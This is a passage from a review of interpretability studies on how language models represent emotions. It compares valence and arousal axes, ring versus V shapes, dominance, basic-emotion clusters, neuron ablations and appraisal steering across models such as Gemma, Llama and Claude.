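A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), covered six versions of Gemma 2, a base and a post-trained model at each of three sizes. It reports valence correlations between 0.71 and 0.78 and arousal correlations between 0.36 and 0.67. At every size, post-training raised the valence correlation and lowered the arousal correlation, but by less than the thresholds Hollowell had set in advance. The first component's share of the variance fell from 31.6 percent in the smallest base model to 26.7 percent in the largest, while its match with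 valence hardly changed. Larger models may therefore distinguish emotions in more ways besides pleasantness. However, Google trained the two smaller sizes partly on the outputs of a larger model, so size is not the only difference between the models.

A valence direction does not appear in every model. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used nine short stories, with 50 paraphrases of each, to look for one in 14 models. The direction matched a behavioral measure of valence with a correlation above 0.85 in all six Qwen3 models and in Mistral 7B. The match was weaker in Llama-4-Scout and two Gemma models, and undetectable in three older small models (Pythia, TinyLlama and BLOOM).

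Some of the weaker results may come from reading the wrong layer, since this method uses only the next-to-last one. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the best layer differs greatly between models. In Apertus-8B, the first component was almost unrelated to valence in the first half of the network, but the correlation exceeded 0.60 about two-thirds of the way through. In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by Apertus, the correlation reached 0.79 at layer 13 and fell to near zero by layer 18. The pattern of similarities among emotions stayed much the same across those layers, so the network probably still held the information about valence. Something else had probably come to vary more than valence, and the first component captured that instead.

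### Why arousal is harder to find

Despite the correlation of 0.67, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the axis was not stable. Before layer 27 of Gemma's 46 layers, the second component's correlation with arousal varied between about −0.4 and 0.5. It stabilized only after that, reaching 0.67 at layer 31 and 0.74 at layer 38. Arousal also no longer corresponded to the second component when the components were recomputed from only the 45 rated emotions instead of all 171.

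The reason is probably that Gemma's second and third components are nearly the same size, at 13.4 and 11.6 percent of the variance. A direction halfway between them would account for the average, 12.5 percent, which is almost as much as the second component. A slightly different set of words, or a different layer, can therefore rotate the two components without much change in how the emotions are arranged. At layer 26, for example, the second component alone had a correlation of 0.41 with arousal, while the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71. Sofroniew and colleagues also noticed that arousal in Claude falls on a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

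Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had reported a seemingly conflicting result in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models using texts from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human raters labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They computed each emotion's direction by averaging the activations at the last token of its comments and subtracting the average for neutral comments. In Llama, a single component had a correlation of up to 0.89 with valence, but no single component's correlation with arousal exceeded 0.54.

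They then looked for arousal across several components at once, using ridge regression. If *Z* holds each emotion's positions on the leading components and *y* holds the emotions' arousal ratings, the method chooses weights β that minimize

|*y* − *Z*β|² + λ|β|²

The first term measures the error in predicting the ratings, and the second penalizes large weights to make the method less likely to fit noise. The correlations rose to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. So Llama's activations carry information about arousal, but it is spread across several components.

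Hollowell traced the disagreement to the number of emotion words. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between Gemma's second component and arousal fell to 0.43, and in half of the subsets it was between 0.19 and 0.65. Sun's 0.54 is well within that range, so a short word list is enough to produce the weaker result. The cleanup step and the choice of lexicon did not explain the difference. The correlation was still 0.62 with the full list when Hollowell skipped the cleanup, and 0.64 over 161 emotions with the human ratings that Sun and colleagues used. When Hollowell fitted arousal to several components, the correlation was 0.89, close to the 0.87 that Sun and colleagues found. The two studies also differ in their texts, the tokens they read and the baseline they subtract, any of which might contribute.

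A different method has a similar problem with short lists. *Emo-H2A* (2026), a paper on using a language model's activations to control a robot's face, builds axes for valence, arousal and dominance from words at the two extremes of each scale. In six models, all three axes were unstable when built from only a few words, and they stopped improving at around 50 words.

The table sets these results beside those of van der Ben and colleagues, whose arousal figures depended on which model wrote the stories.

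| Study | Model | Texts | Valence, first component | Arousal, second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude's stories | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude's stories | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit comments | 0.89 | 0.54 (best single component) |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Gemma's stories | 0.76 | 0.45 |
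| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus's stories | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma's stories | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus's stories | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Hollowell fixed the layer in advance, while van der Ben and colleagues report the best result over all layers, which raises their figures. Even so, their arousal figures are the lowest in the table. They suspect that Gemma's stories contain more variation in intensity and more physical signs of arousal. With only nine stories per emotion, they may also have had too little text to find a weak axis reliably.

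The high figures from ridge regression deserve some caution, because 0.97 and 0.87 describe the fit to the same 27 emotions that Sun and colleagues used to fit the regression. In a harder test on 44,728 English words with human ratings, the valence axis predicted the ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, but for the arousal axis the correlation was only 0.23. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word can't supply. This is plausible, since "surprise" could refer to a party or a burglary. But overfitting to 27 emotions would also produce a drop like this, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

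### A ring or a V?

Russell's theory also requires the emotions to form a ring, and Sun and colleagues tried to measure one. They projected the emotion directions onto their valence and arousal axes, fitted a circle, and computed

circularity = mean distance from the fitted center / standard deviation of those distances

On a perfect ring, every emotion is equally far from the center, so the standard deviation of those distances is zero and the score is infinite. The scores were 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B.

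We can compare these scores with those of shapes that have no ring. For a round cloud of random points with a fixed center, where both coordinates follow a bell curve with the same spread, the expected ratio is √(π/2) / √(2 − π/2), or about 1.9. All three models score higher than this. An evenly filled disc scores 2.83, because its mean distance from the center is two-thirds of the radius and the standard deviation is about 0.236 of the radius. By this measure, the emotions in Qwen3-14B are no more ring-like than a filled disc.

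Fitting the center also tends to raise the score, because the center is chosen to make its distances to the emotions as equal as possible. The score does not measure whether the emotions go all the way around the center, so points along a short arc could also score high.

A bigger problem is that Sun and colleagues fitted the axes to ratings. They asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, then chose the directions that best reproduced its answers. If the ratings form a ring, the emotions will form much the same ring when plotted along directions that reproduce the ratings this closely. The researchers note that the method does not strictly guarantee this, because the ratings concern words while the activations come from whole comments. Even so, correlations of 0.97 and 0.87 leave little room for a different shape. Fitting the axes to human ratings instead gave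 similar axes, which shows that the models' ratings are reasonable, but the argument is still circular.

Components that nobody fitted to ratings would be better evidence for a ring. Hollowell plotted Gemma's 171 emotions on the first two components and found them in all four quadrants. "Outraged" and "nervous" were unpleasant and activated; "playful" and "excited" were pleasant and activated; "loving" and "hopeful" were pleasant and calmer; and "depressed" and "sullen" were unpleasant and calmer. This rules out some alternatives to a ring, though a filled disc would also reach every quadrant.

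*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports a different shape, a V with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Choi and Weber asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in GoEmotions comments, then trained a classifier on the activations to tell each pair of emotions apart. The more accurate the classifier, the greater the distance they assigned to the pair. A scaling procedure then turned the distances into a map, much as one can reconstruct a map of cities from the distances between them. Llama 3 70B gave the same layout.

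A V and a ring make different predictions about how valence relates to arousal. With valence *v* and arousal *a* measured from the center, the two shapes are roughly

ring: *v*² + *a*² = 1
V: *a* = *k*|*v*|, with *a* measured up from the neutral point

On the upper half of the ring, arousal is highest where valence is neutral and falls as an emotion becomes more pleasant or unpleasant. On the V, arousal instead rises as valence becomes stronger in either direction. Russell's "tense", which sits at the top of his circle, therefore doesn't fit on a V, and neither does a state that is very pleasant and very calm. The 2009 comparison of dimensional models found that essentially this V arrangement fitted human ratings better than the circumplex.

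Choi and Weber tested their maps against human ratings of valence and arousal for 17 of the GoEmotions categories. They rotated and rescaled the map from each layer to match the ratings as closely as possible, then checked whether the match was better than with shuffled labels. It was significantly better in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma, 17 of 32 in Mistral and 34 of 80 in Llama. At their 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about two, two and four significant layers. Neighboring layers are similar, so the results are not independent. The maps resemble human ratings, but this test doesn't compare how well a V and a ring describe their shape.

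Choi and Weber found evidence for the bend using a second procedure, which measures distance along the curve instead of straight across it. When they reduced the map to one dimension, this procedure kept neighboring emotions together better than the ordinary one did. It had almost no advantage in two or more dimensions, as expected if the emotions lie along a bent line that the procedure can straighten. Sun and colleagues found some indirect support by steering Llama toward pleasant or unpleasant text, which raised the arousal of its writing in both cases.

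The word list may explain part of the V, however. GoEmotions has no label for calm, bored or sleepy, so the low-arousal bottom of Russell's ring is nearly empty. The 171-word list includes quiet states such as "serene," "nostalgic" and "sleepy." With that list, Hollowell found a correlation of only 0.24 between the strength of an emotion's valence and its position on the arousal component, which is a faint V at most. The choice of comments may also matter. Choi and Weber built their maps only from comments that the models had classified correctly, about 19 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Mistral, and these are probably the most clear-cut cases.

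They also found that neither a V nor a ring captures most of the structure. They measured how many dimensions the map really needs with the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λ is the variance along one dimension. The ratio is 1 if a single dimension holds all the variance, and *n* if *n* dimensions share it equally. For Gemma, with 20 emotions, the ratio was about 17 out of a possible 19. For Mistral, with 16 emotions, it was between 9 and 14 out of a possible 15. By this measure, emotions spread over almost as many dimensions as they could.

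This result may reflect the measure of distance as much as the models. Gemma's classifiers averaged more than 90 percent accuracy, close to the 100 percent ceiling, so most pairs of emotions came out almost equally far apart. Points that are all equally far apart need as many dimensions as possible (three form a triangle, which needs two dimensions, and four form a pyramid, which needs three). Joy could be much closer to excitement than to grief in the activations, but the classifiers' accuracy would barely differ between the two pairs if both were easy to separate. This ceiling does not affect the variance shares from the 171 directions, where the first three components hold about half of the variance. Two dimensions are therefore too few, but the structure is less diffuse than a ratio of 17 suggests.

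### How much of this is already in the words?

Charles Osgood and his colleagues found similar axes in 1957. They had people rate many kinds of words on scales such as soft to hard and ugly to beautiful. Three factors accounted for much of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation is close to valence, and activity is close to arousal. The components found in Claude and Gemma may therefore reflect word meaning in general and have little to do with emotion.

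Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found the same kind of structure in embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that a model stores for each token. They defined 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, by averaging the differences between the embeddings of ten pairs of opposites. They placed 301 ordinary words on each scale and compared the positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Three components accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variance across the 28 scales, and they resembled Osgood's three factors. Most of the words do not name emotions, so a model can have a good-to-bad axis without any special knowledge of feelings.

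Hollowell's baseline, which used directions built from Gemma's embeddings alone, tests this point on emotions. The first component of those directions correlated with valence at 0.48, but the second correlated with arousal at only 0.18. By layer 31, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. The follow-up found the same contrast in all six Gemma models, with embedding correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 for valence and 0.12 to 0.18 for arousal.

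The deflationary reading is largely right for valence. Averaging the words of a story, without regard to their order, already recovers a good part of the axis, and the network's layers improve it. For arousal, Hollowell concludes that the network has to build the axis itself. That may be too strong, because the baseline tests only the second component, and arousal often appeared on other components in the early layers. Hollowell also cites work by Geoff Hollis and colleagues showing that people's ratings of affect can be predicted from much older word embeddings, even though arousal isn't among their leading components. A fairer test would predict arousal from several components of the embeddings, check the predictions on emotions left out of the fit, and do the same at layer 31. A much higher score at layer 31 would mean that the network adds information about arousal, while similar scores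 would mean that it only makes arousal more prominent.

These results partly support the circumplex. Its prediction about valence holds in most of the models tested, and its prediction about arousal holds when the word list is long and the stories are varied enough. The ring shape is much less certain. The best evidence for it comes from axes fitted to ratings, while the evidence for a V comes from a list with few quiet emotions. To compare the shapes fairly, researchers would need to compute components without ratings, use a list that covers the whole circle, including intense states that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and score a ring, a V and a filled disc on the same data.

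### Is dominance a third axis?

Fear and anger are close together in valence and arousal, but dominance might separate them, since an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one. Dominance was the third dimension in Russell and Mehrabian's ratings, and it is closely related to Osgood's potency and to Smith and Ellsworth's appraisals of agency and control.

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions and extracted the leading components of its activations. The first component looked like valence (pleasantness). They interpreted the second as dominance, the third as a tendency to approach or avoid, and only the fourth as arousal (intensity). The order of the emotions along the first three components was similar across layers, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.87, and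 OLMo 2 and Ministral had similar components. The emotion directions also carried over to eight collections of human writing in English and other languages, although the distances between emotions were often distorted, especially in OLMo 2.

The evidence for the components is stronger than the evidence for their labels. Reichman and colleagues chose the labels by looking at the order of a handful of emotions, without comparing the positions with human ratings of dominance. Their second component runs from fear and sadness to happiness and surprise, an order that valence would explain about as well as their label does. Their steering experiments used only nine categories, whereas Hollowell could not get a stable second component even with 27 emotions.

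Dominance is also hard to separate from valence because pleasant emotions usually involve a sense of control. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) placed the 27 GoEmotions labels on axes for valence (*V*), arousal and dominance (*D*) in a space of text embeddings. Dominance rose almost one for one with valence, with a slope of 0.91. The paper therefore also computes a corrected score, which removes the part of dominance that valence predicts:

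*D*′ = *D* − (0.91*V* − 0.002)

Fear and anger have almost the same valence (−0.44 and −0.45) and arousal (0.29 and 0.26). Their dominance scores are −0.44 for fear and −0.35 for anger, which become about −0.04 and 0.06 after the correction. Anger scores higher, as expected, but the difference is small compared with the range of valence on the same scale, which runs from −0.51 for annoyance to 0.59 for love.

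The same overlap makes other results hard to interpret. The dominance axis in *Emo-H2A* predicted human ratings of held-out words, but an axis that mostly tracked valence might also have predicted them. *Ousiometrics* (2021) argues that power, danger and structure describe the meanings of words better than valence, arousal and dominance do, so dominance may not be the right third axis to look for.

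Gemma's third component is an obvious place to look for dominance, since it explains 11.6 percent of the variance, almost as much as the second. Hollowell lists this test as an open problem and suggests using a lexicon with dominance ratings for 161 of the 171 emotions. A correlation between the third component and dominance would mean little unless it remained after controlling for valence, and also for arousal, because the second and third components mix easily. If it did remain, and if fear and anger fell on opposite sides, the model's map of emotions would have a main axis that the circumplex leaves out but appraisal theory would suggest.

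## Do models contain separate basic emotions?

Fear and anger are close together on the circumplex, but Ekman considered them separate families with a firm boundary between them. If a language model separates emotions as Ekman did, researchers should find the families without specifying them in advance, and find the same boundaries when they repeat the analysis. Disrupting the model's mechanism for fear should also make it worse at processing fear without affecting how it processes anger, joy or other emotions.

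### Families with movable edges

Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their 171 directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 into ten groups using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into as many groups as the user requests and puts each point with the nearest group center. One group contained joy, excitement and elation, another sadness, grief and melancholy, and a third anger, hostility and frustration. These groups resemble Ekman's families, but the researchers chose the number ten. K-means would also divide a perfectly even ring of emotions into ten arcs, and a reader could probably find a sensible name for each arc.

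It is more informative to ask whether the same groups come back. K-means starts from randomly placed centers, so its results can vary. Hollowell ran it 50 times on the directions from Gemma 2 27B and compared the runs using the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of emotions:

ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*S* is the number of pairs that both runs put in the same group, *E* is the number expected by chance, and *M* is the average number of same-group pairs in the two runs. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average over Gemma's runs was 0.686, and the lowest score was 0.467.

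Hollowell loosely describes this as about a third of assignments changing between runs. Suppose one run separates "afraid," "scared" and "panicked" from "angry," "hostile" and "furious," and the next run moves only "panicked" to the anger group. Then *S* is 4, *E* is 2.8 and *M* is 6.5, so the index is 0.32, although only one word in six has moved. The share of Gemma's words that change groups could therefore be well below a third.

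Average agreement between Gemma's groups and Claude's was 0.660, nearly as high as the agreement between Gemma's own runs. The joy, anger and fear groups matched best. Of the words in either model's joy group, 83 percent were in both, compared with 68 percent for anger and 63 percent for fear. Ekman's other three emotions were less clearly separated. In Gemma, sad words were in a group of 32 that also included states of depletion, and none of the ten groups was named for disgust. The surprise group was loose, with an average of only 45 percent of a word's ten nearest neighbors belonging to the same group, compared with 95 percent for anger. Claude's fear group also included words from Gemma's surprise group.

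The words that changed groups most often included "infatuated," "paranoid," "embarrassed" and "bored." Groups with tight cores and shifting edges fit Cowen and Keltner's gradients better than Ekman's firm boundaries. However, Hollowell kept the number of groups at ten to match the Claude study. If Gemma had six clean families, dividing them into ten groups would force some arbitrary splits, which could differ from run to run. On the other hand, all 50 runs used the same stories, and new stories might move the edges further. In two smaller models, van der Ben and colleagues found that emotions formed more clearly separated clusters with Gemma's stories than with Apertus's.

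The families also partly reflect the vocabulary of the stories. Groups based only on token embeddings had an agreement score of 0.481 with those from deep inside Gemma, about the same as the score between the two least similar runs.

The directions in the fear family mostly share the same top passages, and "frightened" and "scared" have 19 of their top 20 in common. Ekman would expect members of a family to share a theme, but many of these passages describe bodily sensations, so the theme may be agitation rather than fear.

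### Can researchers disturb one emotion at a time?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.2 3B that produce each of Ekman's six emotions. They used 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told the model to reply in anger, fear or one of the other four. They computed a direction for each emotion from the model's activations, then looked for the neurons (single units within a layer) that pushed the residual stream furthest along that direction. They also switched off attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, one at a time to find those that contributed most to each emotion's direction.

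Silencing the top two to four neurons for an emotion in every layer sharply reduced that emotion's score, and silencing many more reduced it little further. Silencing random neurons hardly changed it. The researchers then assembled a circuit of about 560 neurons and attention heads for each emotion. When they boosted a circuit without telling Llama to express an emotion, the reply had the intended emotion 99.65 percent of the time, as judged by another language model. Steering along the emotion directions succeeded 91.22 percent of the time. The circuits worked less well in Qwen2.5 7B, where boosting them at double strength succeeded 66 percent of the time overall and only 18 percent of the time for anger.

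These experiments show that the circuits can produce an emotion, but not that the emotions are separate. When Wang and colleagues silenced the neurons for fear, they measured only the fear score, so the silencing might have weakened anger too. Their evidence for separateness is that different emotions used mostly different neurons, with an average overlap of 0.056, where 1 would mean identical sets. The method favors this result because the researchers subtracted the average of the six emotions before looking for neurons. This cancels out any neuron that pushes equally toward all six, so such a neuron can't appear in any circuit, however important it is.

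The attention heads overlapped much more, at 0.454. Wang and colleagues conclude that the emotions have their own neurons but share pathways for spreading emotional information. Some of the overlap between heads could be due to chance, since each layer of this model has thousands of neurons but only about two dozen heads to choose from. The evidence for specialized heads is also weak in Qwen. Switching off one random head per layer reduced the emotion score by 129 points, more than switching off the top-ranked head did for any emotion except surprise.

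Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, studied recognition instead of expression. They ran almost 300,000 synthetic dialogues, each labeled with one of the six emotions, through two sizes of Llama 3.1 and recorded how often each neuron was active for each emotion. After converting a neuron's six rates into shares *p* that add up to 1, they computed its entropy:

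*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

A neuron active only for fear has an entropy of 0, while one equally active for all six emotions has the maximum, log 6, or about 1.79. The researchers called the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy "emotion neurons". Any network has a lowest 1 percent, so the important test is to switch these neurons off and see what changes.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, masking the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgust from 96.11 to 37.22 percent, but masking the happiness neurons barely affected accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, masking the disgust neurons made almost no difference to disgust, while masking the surprise neurons reduced accuracy on surprise from 93.17 to 73.83 percent. So whether an emotion depends heavily on its own set of neurons can differ from one model to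 another.

Masking one emotion's neurons sometimes affected recognition of another. In the larger model, masking the surprise neurons slightly improved recognition of happiness, perhaps because the model confuses the two. The anger and disgust neurons overlapped by 48 percent in the smaller model and 43 percent in the larger one. Lee and colleagues suggest that when masking has no effect, other neurons compensate, which is possible but hard to distinguish from the masked neurons having been unimportant. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, also warn that conventional masking can produce counterintuitive results, which makes it an unreliable way to verify what neurons do.

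Sparse features might separate emotions better than neurons do, since one neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* tested this on seven Gemma and Llama models, using 9,870 texts labeled with the emotion their writers reported. The researchers removed features one at a time, measured the effect on the model's score for each of six emotions, and kept the features that mattered mainly for one. This left about 250 features per model, which typically appeared in the middle layers and had stronger effects in later layers.

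The emotions differed mainly in how concentrated their features were. Fear depended on a few strong features, while disgust depended on many weak ones that were often active alongside the anger features. In the final layers of Gemma 2 9B, removing an emotion's features changed up to about 80 percent of previously correct answers. Across the models, fear was the easiest to disrupt and disgust the hardest.

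Few features served two emotions. The largest average overlap, between disgust and anger, was 0.12. But the researchers had selected features that mattered mainly for one emotion, so low overlap is not surprising. When they removed an emotion's whole set of features, they counted how often correct answers for that emotion changed, so the results don't show how well the model still recognized the other five.

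The most direct test of whether disabling one emotion spares the others comes from models that process speech. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, switched off the neurons for one emotion at a time in three such models. This impaired recognition of that emotion most and left recognition of the others largely intact, as Ekman's theory predicts. This result may not carry over to text, because a voice has cues such as pitch and loudness that could make emotions easier to separate.

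### Trees of emotion words

Emotions could also form a hierarchy, with a few broad families at the top and finer distinctions below. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for one in the models' outputs, not their activations. They collected 5,000 sentences written by GPT-4o, followed each with "The emotion in this sentence is," and recorded the probability that a model gave to each of 135 emotion words. For two words *a* and *b*, they multiplied the two probabilities in each sentence and added up the results to get *C*ₐᵦ, which is large when the model considers both words likely in the same sentences. Word *a* goes below word *b* in the tree if

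*C*ₐᵦ / *T*ₐ > *t* and *C*ₐᵦ / *T*ₐ > *C*ₐᵦ / *T*ᵦ

*T*ₐ is the sum of *C* between *a* and every word on the list, *T*ᵦ is the same sum for *b*, and *t* is a threshold. Suppose the total is 10 for "optimism" and 40 for "joy", and *C* between them is 5. Joy accounts for half of optimism's total, but optimism for only an eighth of joy's. With a threshold of 0.3, optimism goes below joy.

GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree, while Llama 3.1's trees became larger and deeper as the model grew from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters. The branches resembled an emotion wheel that Phillip Shaver and colleagues published in 1987, which sorts the 135 words into love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. The measured comparison was with this wheel, although Choi and Weber describe the result as matching Robert Plutchik's better-known one. The correlation with Shaver's wheel was 0.38 for the smallest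 Llama, 0.64 for the middle one and 0.51 for the largest, so the likeness did not grow steadily with size.

The rule for building the trees makes them weaker evidence for basic emotions than they appear. *C*ₐᵦ is on both sides of the second condition and cancels, so the condition only requires *b* to have a larger total than *a*. Words that the model considers likely in many sentences have larger totals, so "joy" may end up above "optimism" mainly because it is the more common answer. The method also recovered a hierarchy of wine aromas that resembled a standard aroma wheel, so it finds relations between broad and narrow words in general, not just between emotion words.

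When Okawa and colleagues clustered the models' internal representations instead, the groups differed from the psychological ones. They see this as a reason to prefer their trees. It could equally mean that the familiar emotion families reflect how models use emotion words in their answers, while the activations are organized differently.

The largest Llama's mistakes are better evidence for broad families of emotions. Given stories that implied an emotion without naming it, the model chose the exact word out of 135 only 15.2 percent of the time, but it chose a word from the right one of Shaver's six families 87.1 percent of the time. Most of its errors were therefore between related words. Surprise was again the exception. In a test that people also took, the model recognized surprise 41.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent for people. When the model was wrong, it usually chose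 fear.

### What the word list puts in

Finding a fear direction in a model is not evidence that fear is a basic emotion, because researchers get one direction for each emotion word they start with, whether they use 171 words or Ekman's six. Adding "Sunday-evening dread" to the list would produce another direction, as long as stories about it differ on average from the others. Sofroniew and colleagues note that their method could extract many concepts besides emotions, and they do not claim that emotions have a special status in the model.

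The neuron and circuit studies have a similar problem. Finding neurons whose removal mainly harms recognition of one emotion is better evidence than finding a direction, because the experiment could have failed. But a model might also have such neurons for jealousy or nostalgia, which are not among Ekman's six. Wang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* all tested only those six, so they can't show that basic emotions are more separate than others. To show that, researchers would need to test both kinds of emotion with the same procedure and find that the basic ones are more clearly separated.

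A test could avoid the word list by using a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text without emotion labels. Researchers would pick out the features that are more active in emotional passages than in neutral ones, without sorting the passages by emotion. They would then group features that tend to be active together, let the data determine the number of groups, and repeat the process with new text and a newly trained autoencoder. Finally, they would remove each group and measure how well the model still recognizes many emotions, including some that Ekman did not consider basic. His theory predicts a few stable groups that match his families, and that removing one would mostly impair recognition of emotions in that family. If emotions form gradients, the groups should lack clear boundaries, and removing one should also impair recognition of neighboring emotions.

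No study described here runs that whole test, but some run parts of it. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* used features learned without labels, then selected among them using Ekman's six basic emotions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) found that different emotions shared none of their top six features in a speech-generating model, but it too chose the features by how selectively they responded to each emotion.

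*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) searched 16,384 features for those that were strongly active on emotional text and nearly inactive on neutral text, and found 310. The emotional texts represented eight chosen emotions, so labels still had some influence, but no feature had to belong to a particular emotion. A passage about grief activated features for loss, absence, loneliness, memory, love and physical heaviness, among others, rather than one feature for grief.

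This looks more like an emotion built from parts than a basic one. However, the features for loss and absence could be the theme that, in Ekman's account, all members of an emotion family must share. If so, they should be active in every kind of sadness and mostly inactive in other emotions. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* gives this reading some support, because most of the sadness clusters it reports overlapped around a common core of loss. The other emotions the researchers examined this way were less unified. In some models, joy divided into the pleasure of company and the pleasure of achievement, and disgust divided into revulsion at contamination and revulsion at people who break social norms.

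## Does a model's idea of an emotion vary with the situation, as a person's does?

In some models, the features for joy and for disgust each divide in two, so a model may represent one emotion differently depending on what the emotion is about. Barrett expects such variation in people, while Ekman expects all instances of an emotion to share a core. There is good evidence that the situation determines which emotion a language model represents, but this could be true even if each emotion had the same pattern every time. It is harder to test whether a single emotion varies from one instance to the next as it does in people, and the most direct comparison suggests that it varies much less.

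### How context changes the emotion a model represents

Sofroniew and colleagues found that changing the dose in a message about Tylenol changed the emotion scores in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To see where in the network this happens, they then wrote a message from a cheerful user who has just taken Tylenol, no longer feels pain and wants help getting more. The dose was 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. At the digit that differs, the early layers showed no systematic difference between the versions. In the late layers, the "terrified" score was higher for the dangerous dose, and the gap was largest just before Claude's reply. The user sounds equally happy in both versions, so the score depends on what the number means in that sentence.

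Earlier context also affects how the model represents later words. In another pair of messages, a user says that married life has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party in the same words. In the early layers, the two versions differed most at "hard" and "good" and hardly at all during the description of the party. The versions still differed there in the late layers, and the "happy" score before the reply was much higher in the "good" version.

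Negation takes several layers to affect the emotion score. In the early layers, the score at the emotion word was similar whether the user was feeling the emotion or *not* feeling it. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero.

The dose and party results each come from a single template, but all three tests suggest that the early layers mostly reflect the words and the later layers reflect what the words mean together. Each score measures only how much of the average fear pattern is present, so the tests can't show whether fear of an overdose differs in kind from fear of a burglar.

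### Changing an appraisal

Appraisal theory predicts more specifically that changing an evaluation, such as who is to blame, will change the emotion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested this with 6,800 short accounts of emotional events. The people who lived through the events had chosen their emotion from a list of 13 and rated the event on 23 appraisals. Ten models from five families had to name the emotion.

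The researchers first looked for the layers that determine the model's answer. Linear probes could identify the emotion well by the middle of each network and improved little after that. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, accuracy leveled off around layer 10. The researchers then copied activations from one account into the model as it processed another account with a different emotion, to see whether its answer would switch. Copying the output of the attention heads switched the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers (9 to 11 in Llama 3.2 1B).

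Next, they trained a probe for each appraisal, which gave them a direction *v*ₐ that predicts people's ratings of, for example, another person's responsibility. Appraisals tend to go together, so they removed the part of *v*ₐ that the other appraisal directions could account for, and added the remainder *z*ₐ to the activation *h* with strength β:

*z*ₐ = *v*ₐ − *P* *v*ₐ
*h*′ = *h* + β *z*ₐ / |*z*ₐ|

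*P* projects onto the space spanned by the other appraisal directions. At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, increasing another person's responsibility made the model answer "anger" more often, and reducing it produced more "guilt." Increasing pleasantness produced more joy and pride, while reducing it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. These shifts match Smith and Ellsworth's findings about people. In earlier layers, the same changes gave results that made no psychological sense, and in later layers they had no effect.

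The researchers also increased pleasantness and another person's responsibility together, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. The text reports an increase in pride but not in joy, while a figure caption reports an increase in joy. Joy would fit the theory better, because people usually feel pride when they consider themselves responsible.

Tak and colleagues caution that the appraisals may merely accompany the emotions in the model, or follow from them. Their method doesn't rule this out because it removes an appraisal's overlap with the other appraisals, but not with the emotions. In Llama's early and middle layers, the direction for another person's responsibility partly overlaps with the anger direction. Adding it could therefore push the answer toward anger without the model computing who is responsible. A stricter test would remove the emotion directions from *z*ₐ before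 adding it, then check whether the answer still changes.

The choice of examples also limits what the study can show about variation. The researchers analyzed only the accounts where the model and the writer agreed on the emotion, at least 2,700 for the models they studied. This ensured they studied successful inferences, but it left out many people who had reacted unusually, such as someone who felt relieved at being fired. Even a flawless version of the experiment would mainly show that blame helps a model choose between anger and guilt. The model could still represent anger at a thief and anger at a friend with the same pattern.

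### The objection that the patterns are too consistent

Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude interprets situations flexibly, somewhat as people do when they appraise them, but object that it seems to use the same pattern for a given emotion every time. They argue that people assemble each emotion anew through appraisal, so brain activity varies between people and between instances of the same emotion. A consistent fear vector therefore "looks more like a learned semantic representation than a flexible emotional process."

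The objection assumes that human brains lack consistent patterns for emotions and that models have them. Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains have such patterns, and the published results on Claude don't establish how consistent its patterns are.

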